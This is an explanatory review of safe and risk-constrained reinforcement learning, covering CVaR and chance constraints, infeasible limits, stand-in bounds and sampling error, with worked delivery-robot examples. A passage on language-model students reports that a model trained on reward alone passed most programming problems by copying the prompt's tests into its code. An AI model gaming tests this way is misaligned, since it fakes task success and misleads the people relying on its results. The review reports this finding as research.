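CeSoR begins with α = 1, so that every episode counts, and lowers α steadily to its target over the first 80% of training. Greenberg and colleagues found that this schedule was not enough by itself. While α was high, the agent learned the short path, which has the best average return. By the time α was low enough to make the short path unattractive, the agent had stopped trying the long one.

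CeSoR therefore also changes the training conditions. In 80% of episodes, it draws the guard's presence and charge from a distribution that it shifts towards values that have led to low returns, and it reweights the episodes to correct for the shift. The agent then encounters successes on the long path and failures on the short path while it is still learning from both.

This method requires control over the environment, which usually means using a simulator. It also makes training unsafe, because the agent starts without risk aversion and the method deliberately exposes it to more danger than normal. A delivery robot, for example, could not safely be trained this way among real pedestrians.

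### Exploring optimistically

ORAC keeps WCSAC's cautious learning rule but collects experience with a bolder, exploratory policy. It trains several critics from different random starting points and uses their disagreement to measure uncertainty. To choose exploratory actions, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost where the critics disagree. It also puts less weight on cost wherever the lowered cost estimate is below the limit. The exploratory policy must stay close to the learned one, and McCarthy and colleagues shrink the permitted distance to zero by the end of training.

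In the maze, critics trained on little data from the long path are likely to give different estimates of its cost, so the optimistic estimate is low and the agent tries the path. Once the agent has found that the cost is 4, the critics' estimates converge and the extra optimism disappears. This fits the improvement from 60% to 100% of runs, and from 30% to 80% with the rarer guard.

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC does not guarantee safe exploration. Li and colleagues tested ORAC's exploration with different critics in simulated driving. While learning to overtake, the agent crashed or left the road 3,215 times, compared with 1,570 for SAC-Lagrangian. The ratio was also about two to one at an intersection and a T-junction.

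Despite the extra accidents, the ORAC-style agent was still overly cautious and ran out of time in 887 of 2,000 overtaking test episodes. Li and colleagues' own method, COX-Q, never ran out of time, and the two had almost the same number of collisions (97 and 99). The cost limit of 0.01 may explain the timeouts, because the ORAC-style agent's estimated cost nearly always exceeded it. ORAC puts extra weight on cost when the estimate is over the limit, so its exploration may have become mostly a search for lower cost.

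When the agent is already over its cost limit, COX-Q allows only exploratory moves that should not raise cost, and it avoids directions that would lower reward. It had 1,665 accidents while learning to overtake, close to SAC-Lagrangian's total. But it relies on accurate cost estimates, and the estimates are least accurate early in training. Li and colleagues also trained each driving agent only once.

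### Capping returns

Mead and colleagues use every episode but reduce any return above a cap to the cap. Episodes that reach the target now affect the update, and unusually lucky ones can't outweigh the bad ones. They prove that this gives the same optimal policies as maximising CVaR if the cap is the VaR of the best CVaR policy, which is the return that separates the worst fraction α of that policy's episodes from the rest.

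Nobody knows this value before training, so the method estimates it from the current policy and never lets the cap fall below a chosen minimum. Mead and colleagues usually set the minimum slightly above the score for doing nothing, so that a success always counts for more than inaction. On their maze with continuous positions, they compared three methods over six seeds:

| Method | Long path | Short path | Never reached the target |
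|---|---|---|---|
| Return Capping | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR-PPO | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Standard CVaR method | 0 | 0 | 6 |

CVaR-PPO also learns only from the worst episodes but uses PPO's update rule.

Return Capping doesn't need control over the environment, but it is sensitive to the value of the minimum cap. In the mazes, the theoretically correct value worked badly because the short path's higher return attracted the agent before it had found the long one. To find a suitable minimum in a lunar landing task, Mead and colleagues first had to train a risk-neutral agent, which took 400,000 extra steps.

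Luo and Delage (2026) tested Return Capping independently in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* and got less favourable results. It earned high returns in their maze but did not settle on the long path in all ten seeds. However, they used the theoretically correct cap, which had worked badly for Mead and colleagues. Their own method adds a second, VaR-based learning signal that uses all the data, and it quickly settled on the long path.

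Return Capping does not limit harm during training either, since the agent has to meet the guard to learn that the short path is risky. Methods that do limit harm during training face the original problem again. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) presents one such method, which starts from a previously learned policy and aims to satisfy the constraint throughout training. Making the method more pessimistic about cost reduced exploration, which the paper calls an inherent trade-off.

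### How to recognise a timid agent

The clearest evidence of timidity is another policy that satisfies the same constraint and earns much more. It can come from a different algorithm, a hand-written rule or a luckier seed. When no such policy is at hand, an evaluator can look for these signs:

- **The agent has low cost and rarely finishes the task.** Low cost alone proves little, since a good policy may not need its whole budget. Timeouts are more telling, especially if they don't reduce accidents. In the overtaking test, the ORAC-style agent collided in 8.7% of the episodes that didn't time out, compared with 5% for COX-Q.
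- **Some seeds succeed and others do nothing.** The price of a constraint is the same for every seed. When three WCSAC runs in ten find the long path, the other seven can't blame the constraint for their low return. An average over seeds hides this, and so does leaving out failures. Mead and colleagues dropped two of eight CVaR-PPO runs from the main plot of a driving task because they never reached the goal, although an appendix includes them.
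- **Return depends heavily on training settings.** If a different learning rate, starting value of λ or exploration method restores the return while the constraint still holds, the constraint did not cause the loss.
- **The agent's updates contain no successes.** This applies when the objective is CVaR of return. A log of how many episodes succeed, and how many of those the update uses, would have exposed the problem in Greenberg and colleagues' maze by the 15th batch.

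If the agent does nothing on every seed, comparing seeds can't show why, because there may be no policy that can do the task and stay within the risk limit.

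## What happens when no policy can satisfy the constraint?

Sometimes many policies satisfy the expected-cost constraint but none satisfies a stricter constraint at the same limit. This happens when the agent can't prevent some bad episodes.

Suppose a crowd surrounds the delivery robot in 1% of shifts wherever it is, even if parked, and each of those shifts has a cost of 100. In all other shifts, a parked robot has no cost. The limit is 25. Parking gives the lowest possible cost in every shift, so if a parked robot fails a constraint, every policy fails it.

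| Constraint | Value for a parked robot | Can any policy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 1 | yes |
| Chance | 1% of shifts over the limit | only if ε is at least 1% |
| CVaR | 100 at α = 0.01, 50 at α = 0.02 | only if α is at least 4% |
| Worst case | 100 | no |

Random variation with no upper bound has a similar effect. If the cost of a shift is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, the worst 5% of shifts average 20.3 and the worst 0.1% average 26.8. With a true normal distribution, the worst-case constraint can't be satisfied at any finite limit. Real costs are bounded because a shift lasts a limited number of seconds, but the bound may be far above any useful limit.

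Small risks also add up. If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep the risk for the whole episode at 5%, the risk per step must fall to about 0.005%, or one in 19,500. The original 0.1% per step would satisfy an expected-cost constraint that allows an average of one violation per episode. The 0.005% figure assumes that violations are independent across steps. If violations still averaged one per episode but came in bursts of 100, only 1% of episodes would contain any.

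### Impossible from the start, from here, or only for the approximation

In the crowd example, the worst-case constraint is impossible to satisfy from the start of the shift. In other tasks, the agent could have satisfied the constraint but has reached a state from which it no longer can. A robot sliding on ice towards a pedestrian may not have violated the constraint yet, but braking won't help. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) distinguishes the set of safe states from the largest feasible set within it. The sliding robot is in a safe state outside the feasible set, and to avoid this it has to slow down before reaching the ice.

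A constraint can also be possible while the approximation used in training is not. With ε = 0.02, the parked robot satisfies the chance constraint, because only 1% of its shifts exceed 25. But an agent trained with CVaR at α = 0.02 can't get below 50. Canary's mean-and-variance bound is stricter still. At ε = 0.02 the average cost must be at least

√(1/0.02 − 1) = 7

standard deviations below the limit. The parked robot's average is only 2.4 standard deviations below it.

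An agent can miss such a bound even when some policy could meet it. In Tangri and Calliess's tests on EcoAnt and PointGoal, all 60 Canary runs ended with the bound unmet. The median distance from the limit was 6.1 standard deviations on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, short of the required 7. Yet 56 of the 60 runs kept true violations within 2%. On EcoAnt, at least, some policy could have met the bound, because a robot that applies no force uses no energy and always has zero cost.

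### What training methods do

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) describes training as increasing the Lagrange multiplier λ until the constraint holds. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, λ keeps growing. Suppose the lowest average cost any policy can achieve is 30 and the limit is 25. With a step size of 0.01, λ grows by at least 0.05 per update and reaches 500 within 10,000 updates. The agent would then give up 500 parcels to avoid one unit of cost.

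Eventually the agent minimises cost, and reward affects its choice only between policies whose costs are almost equal. That may be an acceptable fallback, but the operator gets no warning, and the result looks just like overly cautious learning in a task where a safe policy exists.

An impossible constraint can also lead the agent to violate other constraints it could have satisfied. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that when the agent satisfies one of several constraints, that constraint's multiplier falls, and training can focus on the reward and the other constraints. If the constraint is impossible, its multiplier rises instead, which shifts training away from the reward and the other constraints.

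*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) proves that the optimal multiplier stays bounded if some policy keeps its expected cost strictly below the limit. The paper calls this assumption mild because designers usually know of such a policy. The assumption is less mild for the stricter constraints, as the parked robot example shows. Even where it holds, the bound on the return lost by tightening a limit goes to infinity as the policy's margin shrinks to zero.

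Multipliers can also help identify the states where no policy is safe. *Feasible Actor-Critic* gives each state its own multiplier. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the safety limit doesn't restrict the agent, finite where it does, and infinite where no policy is safe. After a finite amount of training, every multiplier is still finite, so someone has to choose a threshold above which a state is treated as having no safe policy.

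Penalty methods, such as that of Sootla and colleagues, guarantee the constraint in the worst case only if the penalty for overspending the budget is infinite and the optimal policy has a finite score. If every policy has some chance of overspending, however small, they all score minus infinity, so a robot that breaks the limit once a year scores the same as one that breaks it every day.

A finite penalty makes the scores differ again, but it also lets extra return outweigh extra violations. Suppose one policy earns 100 and exceeds the limit in 2% of episodes, and another earns nothing and exceeds it in 1%. If the penalty applies once per violation, the agent prefers the safer policy only when the penalty is above 10,000.

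Penalties that large can cause trouble in training. On the double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 brought some back. The differences were small, and they suspect numerical problems. Their penalty is also the same at every step after the budget runs out, so an agent that has exceeded it has no incentive to limit further harm.

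Canary changes its goal when it can't find a permitted policy. Each update considers only policies close to the current one, and there are three possibilities:

- **Both limits are within reach.** If a nearby policy meets both the average-cost limit and the tail bound, Canary maximises return under both.
- **Only the average is within reach.** Canary ignores return and gets as close as it can to the tail bound while keeping average cost within the limit.
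- **Neither is within reach.** Canary ignores both return and the tail bound, and lowers average cost.

Average cost comes first because the tail bound is valid only when average cost is within the limit. A recovery update doesn't show that the constraint is impossible to satisfy, since a suitable policy may exist further from the current one. Tangri and Calliess note that none of the three updates guarantees that the chance constraint is met.

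### A driving limit that every method exceeded

Keswani and colleagues also tested their agents in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, using five seeds. The car follows a random route made of three road sections, such as curves and roundabouts, in moderate traffic. Hitting something or leaving the road incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.1. An expected-cost constraint therefore allows accidents in at most 10% of episodes, and a CVaR constraint at α = 0.5 allows them in at most 5%.

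Every method ended training above the limit. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic. They may be right, but the comparison includes neither an agent trained only to avoid accidents nor a car that stays parked, and either might have met the limit. WCSAC and Safe Langevin SAC also kept high returns, which suggests that their multipliers did not yet outweigh the reward and that longer training might have lowered both cost and return.

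### A language model that must stay close to its teacher

*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji et al., 2026) applied a worst-case constraint to language models. Small "student" models were trained to solve maths problems while keeping their reasoning close to what a larger "teacher" model would write. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1. Each token (a word or part of a word) has a cost of −ln p, where p is the probability the teacher gives it. At every point in the answer, the average cost so far must stay within a limit. With a limit of ln 4, the geometric mean of the teacher's probabilities so far must never drop below 1/4.

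An answer that crosses the limit gets −20 instead of the reward. As with Sootla and colleagues' method, the worst-case guarantee holds only as the penalty goes to infinity, and only if an optimal policy still has a finite score.

To check that some policy can satisfy the constraint, Zimmer and colleagues propose collecting correct answers from a student that has learned to imitate the teacher, recording the highest running average cost in each, and setting the limit near the top of that range. Most of those answers then satisfy the limit, so a policy that gave only the ones that do would satisfy it too.

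The check doesn't cover a student that samples its answers, though. A standard language model gives every token some probability above zero, so it can always produce some unlikely string of tokens that breaks the limit. With an infinite penalty, all such students would score minus infinity. The penalty of −20 keeps their scores finite, but it can only make violations rare.

The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with the share of answers that stayed within the 1/2 limit in brackets. Zimmer and colleagues used this limit to test every model. Qwen and Llama are model families, and MATH and GSM-Symbolic are sets of problems.

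| Training | Qwen, MATH | Llama, MATH | Qwen, GSM-Symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 34.8 (29%) | 18.8 (14%) | 76.2 (1%) |
| Probability at least 1/4 | 34.9 (81%) | 20.5 (57%) | 76.1 (84%) |
| Probability at least 1/2 | 33.8 (87%) | 18.1 (63%) | 73.0 (60%) |
| Probability at least 3/4 | 28.8 (86%) | 16.9 (65%) | 67.4 (86%) |

The loosest limit didn't reduce accuracy compared with training on reward alone. Tightening it from 1/4 to 3/4 lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 8.7 percentage points. Zimmer and colleagues think the student models are too small to imitate their teachers that closely, and that the strict limit keeps them from finding simpler methods they could carry out. A small model may therefore be unable to meet a limit that a large one can.

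The size of the penalty matters too. If it applies once per answer, a method that is always right but crosses the limit more than about once in 21 attempts scores worse on average than one that is always wrong but stays within the limit.

Training with a worst-case constraint did not guarantee that the students would satisfy it on new problems. Nearly all answers satisfied the constraint during training, but on new problems the students trained with the 1/2 limit broke it in 13% to 40% of answers. Zimmer and colleagues attribute the drop in compliance to differences between training and test problems.

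In a separate programming test, a student trained on reward alone passed 92% of problems, mostly by copying the tests from the prompt into its code. Only 1.8% of its answers both passed and had sound reasoning, according to a judge model. The constrained student passed 45.6%, and 34.2% of its answers met both conditions. The constraint halved the return, but most of the lost return had come from cheating. An ordinary penalty for deviating from the teacher worked almost as well as the constraint, with 34.0% of answers meeting both conditions.

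### A safety filter with no solution

*Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) places a safety filter between a humanoid robot's walking policy and its motors. At every control step, the filter searches for the command closest to the policy's that respects the limits on joint position, speed and torque and keeps the robot from hitting itself. Sometimes these requirements conflict and no such command exists. Kushwaha and Biron list this as an open problem for filters of this type.

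On the real robot, the better version of the filter cut violations from 10.04 to 0.80 per second. The filter sometimes had no feasible solution, but only in simulation on uneven ground, where each controller had 200 trials. The infeasibility rate was about 5% for the version that stays close to the policy's torques and about 11% for the version that stays close to its accelerations. The paper doesn't specify whether these are percentages of runs or control steps. Five per cent of runs would be ten runs, while 5% of steps would be about half a second in a typical ten-second run.

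When the filter had no solution, the robot either damped its joint movements or followed the original policy with a cap on torque. Neither fallback preserves the formal guarantee. Median survival was 10 to 11 seconds under every controller, and the choice of fallback made no significant difference.

A filter can also have a solution at every step and still fail to protect the robot. In a fast walking test on flat ground, the filter eliminated all violations of its constraints, which did not include staying upright, but every filtered run ended in a fall.

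### Ways out

Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants a CVaR constraint at α = 0.02 with a limit of 25, which no policy can satisfy because of the unavoidable crowds. The operator's options differ in how they affect the return and the guarantee.

| Response | Effect on return | What remains of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit to 60 | The robot can work, with a cost of up to 20 in every ordinary shift | CVaR stays within 60 |
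| Use a chance constraint with ε = 0.02 | The robot can work, with a cost of up to 25 in ordinary shifts | At most 2% of shifts exceed 25, by any amount |
| Minimise violations first | Return only decides between equally safe policies | The lowest achievable violation rate, with no figure promised in advance |
| Switch to a known safe policy | The robot loses return only while the safe policy is in control | As strong as the safe policy, if the switch comes early enough |
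| Decline to act | The robot earns nothing in that shift | None, because crowds also surround a parked robot |

Raising the limit allows for unavoidable crowds, but it also lets the robot incur more cost in shifts where it could have been careful. Allowing a small probability ε of exceeding the limit keeps the original limit for the other shifts, but this suits only tasks where something else caps the cost of a shift that exceeds it.

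Minimising violations first loses no return here, because any policy that keeps ordinary shifts within 25 has the same 1% violation rate as parking. In other tasks, the same rule could give up most of the return to lower the rate from 1.01% to 1.00%, so the operator needs to decide what difference is small enough to ignore.

Declining to act works better if the robot can predict the danger and wait indoors, which a humanoid in mid-stride can't do. When the robot can decline, the guarantee covers only the work shifts it accepts, so the operator should report how many it refuses.

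Sootla and colleagues concede that a worst-case constraint can be too restrictive for some applications, and call it a design choice.

### Testing feasibility before training for reward

1. Test simple cautious policies, such as standing still or an existing controller. If one of them satisfies the constraint, the constraint is feasible.
2. If none does, remove the reward and train an agent to minimise the quantity in the constraint, such as CVaR at the chosen α. An agent that minimises average cost may learn a different policy.
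3. Measure the result on new episodes. About 150 episodes without a violation are enough to put the violation rate below 2% with 95% confidence. For 0.1%, it takes about 3,000.
4. If the agent still fails, replay its failed episodes in a simulator, using a planner that knows every random event in advance. If even this planner can't avoid violations in 1% of all episodes, no policy can satisfy a chance constraint with ε below about 1%. If the planner succeeds, the question stays open, because a real agent has no such foresight.
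5. If training for reward will use an approximation such as Canary's bound, check that the cautious policy satisfies the approximation as well as the real constraint.

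## How much of the loss comes from the method rather than from the guarantee?

A training method can lose more return than its constraint requires, even if it learns well and a suitable policy exists. This is often because the method enforces a stricter constraint than the operator asked for. In the 2% tests by Tangri and Calliess, for example, every constrained method except CPO enforced a stricter one.

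Researchers call such a stand-in a safe approximation. Every policy that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint, but some policies that satisfy the original fail the stand-in. Stand-ins are popular because the share of episodes over a limit is awkward to train on. That share doesn't depend on how far each episode is above or below the limit, so it gives the agent no signal that it is getting closer.

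### How much margin each rule needs

Suppose at most 2% of the delivery robot's shifts may exceed the limit, so ε = α = 0.02. If costs follow a normal distribution, the chance constraint requires the average cost to be at least 2.05 standard deviations below the limit, because 2% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. The CVaR constraint requires a margin of 2.42 standard deviations, which is the average distance of that top 2% from the mean.

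Canary uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape with mean μ and variance σ², as long as μ is below the limit:

P(C > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.02 gives Canary's margin of 7 standard deviations. The table applies this margin to a robot with a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 3.

| Rule at 2% | Margin in standard deviations | Highest average cost allowed |
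|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint, normal costs | 2.05 | 18.8 |
| CVaR constraint, normal costs | 2.42 | 17.7 |
| Cantelli's inequality, costs of any shape | 7 | 4.0 |

If each unit of average cost yields four parcels and the standard deviation stays the same, using Cantelli's inequality instead of the exact chance constraint loses about 59 parcels per shift. If costs really are normal, the robot gains almost nothing from this loss. Under Cantelli's inequality it would exceed the limit about once in 800 billion shifts, far less often than the chance constraint allows.

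The margin of 7 standard deviations is still the smallest that works for every distribution. A robot whose cost is 3.57 in 98% of shifts and 25 in the other 2% has a mean cost of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, so its bad shifts lie 7 standard deviations above the mean. With any smaller margin, the cost would exceed the limit more than 2% of the time for some distribution of this kind.

Assuming normal costs can also lead to the opposite error, underestimating how often the limit is violated. Canary's runs settled at a median of 6.1 standard deviations below the limit on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, a normal distribution predicts violation rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million. The actual rates were 0.2% and 1.1%, which Tangri and Calliess calculate to be about 2 million and 30,000 times higher than predicted.

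These figures concern the far tail, so they don't show that a margin of 2.05 standard deviations would have been too small for a 2% limit. If a robot's cost is zero in 99% of shifts and 1,000 in the rest, only 1% of shifts have costs more than 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. The error can affect CVaR more, because CVaR depends on how high the rare costs are. WCSAC assumes normal costs, which may partly explain why it exceeded its CVaR limit by so much in one of McCarthy and colleagues' tests.

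### What Canary left unused

Tangri and Calliess divide Canary's unused risk into two kinds. Inequality slack arises because the bound is loose, so even a policy exactly at the bound violates the limit less often than allowed. Optimiser slack arises when training stops inside the bound, even though the bound allows a policy with a higher return.

No run on EcoAnt or PointGoal met Canary's own bound, so all the unused risk there is inequality slack. This includes the nine tenths of the permitted 2% that Canary left unused on EcoAnt. At the median distances above, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% on EcoAnt and 3.8% on PointGoal, about 13 and 3.5 times the actual rates. On IcyLake, 22 of the 30 runs settled inside the bound and so had both kinds of slack.

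This division doesn't show how much more return an agent could have earned by using the rest of the allowed risk. Combining two trained agents gives a rough estimate. On EcoAnt, an agent that used CPO's policy in 64% of episodes and Canary's in the rest would exceed the limit in 2% of episodes and earn about 159, compared with Canary's 81. So at least 78 points of Canary's loss are unnecessary for meeting the chance constraint. On PointGoal, the same calculation gives a smaller increase, from 4.0 to 5.5.

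Some of the 78-point loss may come from Canary's recovery updates, which ignore return while the bound cannot be met, rather than from the looseness of the bound. A method with the same bound but a different recovery rule might have achieved a higher return.

An agent that leaves some of its allowed risk unused also doesn't always lose return. On the Ant speed task, the best agent that Keswani and colleagues trained had an average cost of 3.6, against a limit of 25, and earned a return of 3,104. Another agent exceeded the limit, with an average cost of 40, and earned 2,948.

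### Replacing a probability with an average

The simplest stand-in for a chance constraint is a tighter limit on average cost. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

P(C > d) ≤ E[C] / d

so keeping the average cost at or below εd is enough. For the delivery robot with a limit of 25 and ε = 0.05, the average may be at most 1.25. A robot with a cost of 10 in every shift never exceeds the limit, but its average is eight times too high for this rule.

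The stand-in that Chen and colleagues study, which limits the expected number of unsafe steps per episode to δ, can also be stricter than necessary. It agrees with the chance constraint only when every failure lasts a single step. Suppose δ = 0.05 and a policy fails in 2% of episodes, staying unsafe for ten steps each time. The policy satisfies the chance constraint, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, four times the stand-in's limit. To meet that limit, it would have to fail in at most 0.5% of episodes.

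The return lost to this stand-in is at most λδT/(T + 1), the bound given earlier from Theorem 1 of Chen and colleagues. The theorem assumes that the policy's parameters can represent every possible policy. For a large neural network that can only approximate them, the bound needs an extra error term, which shrinks as the network grows. The two constraints are the same at δ = 0, but the bound may not shrink as δ approaches zero, because the multiplier λ can grow.

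In the navigation tests, the bound tended to shrink as safety increased when the policy was flexible, but it showed no such trend in a second version of the task with a cruder policy formula. In both versions, agents trained with a penalty on the probability of failure tended to get higher returns than equally safe agents penalised for time spent unsafe.

Chen and colleagues found a similar advantage in a simulated moon landing with a speed limit, over ten runs per method. The agent trained on the probability kept to the speed limit throughout 93.3% of landings, compared with 89.0% for the agent trained on the average, and their returns were similar. On CarGoal1, a navigation task, the probability-trained agent had a return of 14.6 and kept 99% of episodes safe, while the average-trained agent had a return of 7.9 and kept 89% safe. The CarGoal1 agents also used different learning algorithms,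 so the difference can't be attributed to the constraint alone. On PointGoal1, the difference in return was well within the noise.

Lu and Yi measured the loss from a stand-in without any learning involved. Their task is to charge and discharge a battery on a small simulated power grid, and at most 15% of runs may exceed an overload limit of 0.3. The stand-in, based on Markov's inequality, keeps the average overload within 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045. They calculated the best policy under each rule from the true model of the grid:

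| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic policy under the chance constraint | 4.46376 |
| Best mixture of policies under the stand-in | 4.45525 |
| Policy their chance-constrained method chose with little data | 4.45213 |

The stand-in loses 0.0085, or 0.2% of the return, and more data cannot remove this loss. This figure is probably a slight underestimate, because only the stand-in was allowed to mix policies. The further caution in the last row came from too few samples. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the chance-constrained method chose the best policy in all 60 trials. A learner using the stand-in returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer, because its safety margin for sampling error was added to an already tight limit.

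A loose stand-in can also work well in practice. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. Training directly on the probability of failure tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so the paper used expected cost as a stand-in. Returns were close to those of unconstrained PPO, with far fewer violations, and the policies also worked on the real robots. Returns may have stayed close because safety and reward mostly align in these tasks, since a robot that falls over can't keep walking.

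The robots in these tests were safer than the formal guarantee ensured, as the paper acknowledges. The researchers discounted later costs because this improved training, but it also made late failures count for less. With 500 steps per episode, as in the humanoid tasks, and a discount factor of 0.99, for example, the guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate would be 30 times the nominal δ. A nominal 5% would become 150%, which guarantees nothing.

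### Estimating a tail from a few episodes

A method also has to estimate its constraint from a limited batch of episodes, which contains few rare events. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, an estimate of CVaR at α = 0.02 uses only the worst 20. If the method estimates the violation rate directly and the policy exceeds the limit in 0.2% of episodes, only about two episodes contain a violation. Canary's estimates of the mean and variance use every episode that has any cost.

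Tangri and Calliess express this as relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. Under some regularity conditions, for a batch of N episodes, it is proportional to

- 1/(pN) for the violation rate, where p is the policy's actual rate
- 1/(αN) for CVaR
- 1/(fN) for Cantelli's inequality, where f is the share of episodes with any cost

Going from α = 0.5 to α = 0.02 therefore takes 25 times as many episodes for the same relative precision. Consistent with the theory, measurements on IcyLake showed that as the permitted violation rate fell, the relative variance grew for the violation rate and for CVaR but stayed flat for Cantelli's inequality. This advantage of Cantelli's inequality depends on most episodes having some cost, because the mean and variance are also hard to estimate when costs are rare.

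Noise can reduce return because an agent whose violation rate swings widely has to keep its average rate lower to stay within the limit. On EcoAnt, the violation rate of CVaR-CPO had a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points over the second half of a run, compared with 0.14 for Canary. An agent with swings that large can hardly stay below 2% throughout unless its average rate is close to zero. The number of informative episodes doesn't fully explain the difference, because CPO had about as few as CVaR-CPO and its rate varied by only 0.42 points. On IcyLake, the violation rates of CVaR-CPO and Canary were almost equally steady.

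An operator who wants a guarantee despite estimation error has to tighten the limit. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in a CVaR estimate is at most the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated cost distribution divided by √α. If that typical error is one unit, the CVaR estimate could be off by up to 1.4 at α = 0.5 and 7.1 at α = 0.02. To be certain of meeting a limit of 25 at α = 0.02, the operator would have to train with a limit of 17.9. Most actual errors will be smaller, so much of this margin will be unnecessary.

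The margins are also large when the operator only has to choose from a short list. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (Kim and Jang, 2026) studies how to choose a series of treatments or repairs under a budget. One of its tests compares 17 notification policies using a trial of an alcohol-reduction app with 349 participants. Sampling error requires a margin of about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, so an operator who wants to guarantee an overrun rate of at most 20% must choose a policy with an observed rate of at most about 10%. By the same formula, a margin of one point would require about 33,000 participants.

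### Applying the risk measure at every step

Some methods calculate CVaR at each step and add up the results, because standard planning algorithms work one step at a time. This can be far stricter than applying CVaR once to the whole episode.

Suppose the delivery robot commits to a route with ten crossings. At each one, it has an independent 1% chance of passing too close to a pedestrian, which has a cost of 10. With α = 0.02, half of the worst 2% of outcomes at a crossing have a cost of 10 and the other half have no cost, so the CVaR of one crossing is 5. Adding the CVaRs of all ten crossings gives 50, twice the limit of 25. But few shifts have more than one close pass. The worst 2% of shifts average 1.22 close passes, so the CVaR of the whole route is 12.2.

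The step-by-step rule would allow five crossings. If the parcels are spread evenly along the route, the robot loses half its deliveries because the rule is four times as strict as the one the operator wanted. Under this rule, the imaginary opponent who worsens the odds may raise the chance of a close pass from 1% to 50% at every crossing. Under ordinary CVaR, the opponent has one such allowance for the whole shift.

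The loss almost disappears if the robot can turn back. A robot that keeps track of its cost so far can stop after its second close pass. Its cost then never exceeds 20, so it satisfies the step-by-step rule and even the worst-case constraint. It has to stop early in only about 0.4% of shifts.

Chance constraints have a similar problem. Kim and Jang describe two strategies with two stages, where each stage has a 50% chance of costing 1. In the first strategy a single coin toss decides both stages, while in the second each stage has its own toss. With a budget of 1 for the total cost, the first strategy overruns half the time and the second a quarter of the time. A method that looks only at the cost distribution of each stage can't distinguish them, so to be safe it has to treat both as the riskier one. With an overrun limit of 30%, it would reject the second strategy even though that strategy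 meets the limit.

The remaining-budget counter that Lu and Yi use avoids this because it lets a step-by-step calculation measure the risk of the whole episode. Their analysis also doesn't need a separate margin for sampling error at each step. Rounding every charge up adds some caution. If the robot has 40 close passes with a cost of 0.6 each, its total is 24, which is within the limit, but a counter that works in whole units would record 40. A finer counter reduces the error but makes the planning problem larger.

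A step-by-step rule limits the remaining risk at every point in a shift, whereas a plan that satisfies a whole-shift constraint at the start may allow a great deal of risk after the shift has begun badly. If the operator wants this extra protection, some of the lost return comes from the stronger guarantee rather than from a poor method.

### Chance and CVaR rules at equal risk

If CVaR is only a stand-in for a chance constraint, the operator can make it less strict by choosing a larger α. Kim and Jang tested how much difference remains after this adjustment. In four simulated settings, they calculated the cost distribution and outcome of every strategy on a list, where the outcome is the percentage of cases that end well, such as patients who survive. They then selected a strategy from the list under a chance rule and under a CVaR rule.

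The middle columns show how much of a 20% tolerance each rule used. The last column compares outcomes after adjusting the tolerances so that both rules overran the budget equally often.

| Setting | Tolerance used, chance rule | Tolerance used, CVaR rule | Average difference in outcome at equal overrun rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment | 48% | 12% | 0.21 points |
| Tumour treatment | 53% | 7% | 0.58 points |
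| Intensive care | 58% | 17% | 0.04 points |
| Engine maintenance | 30% | 6% | 4.9 points |

The CVaR rule was much stricter at the same nominal tolerance, but the two rules performed almost the same in the three medical settings when their overrun rates were equal. Most of CVaR's apparent disadvantage in those settings came from giving both rules the same tolerance value, which means something different in each.

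In engine maintenance, the CVaR rule did better by 4.9 points because of a single decision. Of the 25 strategies, 23 have equally good outcomes, so the choice matters only at one budget, where a wrong choice loses 56 points. At that budget, the chance rule excluded a strategy that often overran, while the CVaR rule allowed it at a tolerance so loose that it no longer limited the tail. The comparison measures the better outcome under the CVaR rule but not the overruns that the chance rule avoided.

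The close match may not carry over to trained agents. The lists were short (21 strategies for sepsis), which left few ways for the two rules' choices to differ. Rules with equal overrun rates can also differ in the size of their overruns, which matters in tasks like the maze with the guard who charges 200.

### Which losses better methods can remove

| Source of the loss | Remedy | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
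| Loose bound | Raise the nominal tolerance until the measured violation rate is close to the real limit | The proof no longer covers the real limit, so the operator has to rely on tests |
| Expected-cost stand-in | Constrain the probability directly | Learning may stall when violations are rare |
| Sampling error | Collect more episodes, or simulate rare dangers more often and reweight them | More computing time, and a simulator that models those dangers |
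| CVaR at every step | Track the remaining budget and measure risk over the whole episode | Less protection after a bad start |

The first remedy, setting a looser tolerance, is the easiest to try. When Tangri and Calliess varied Canary's tolerance on IcyLake, the actual violation rate settled between a quarter and a half of the chosen value. An operator who wants a 2% violation rate on IcyLake could start with a tolerance of 4% and measure the actual rate.

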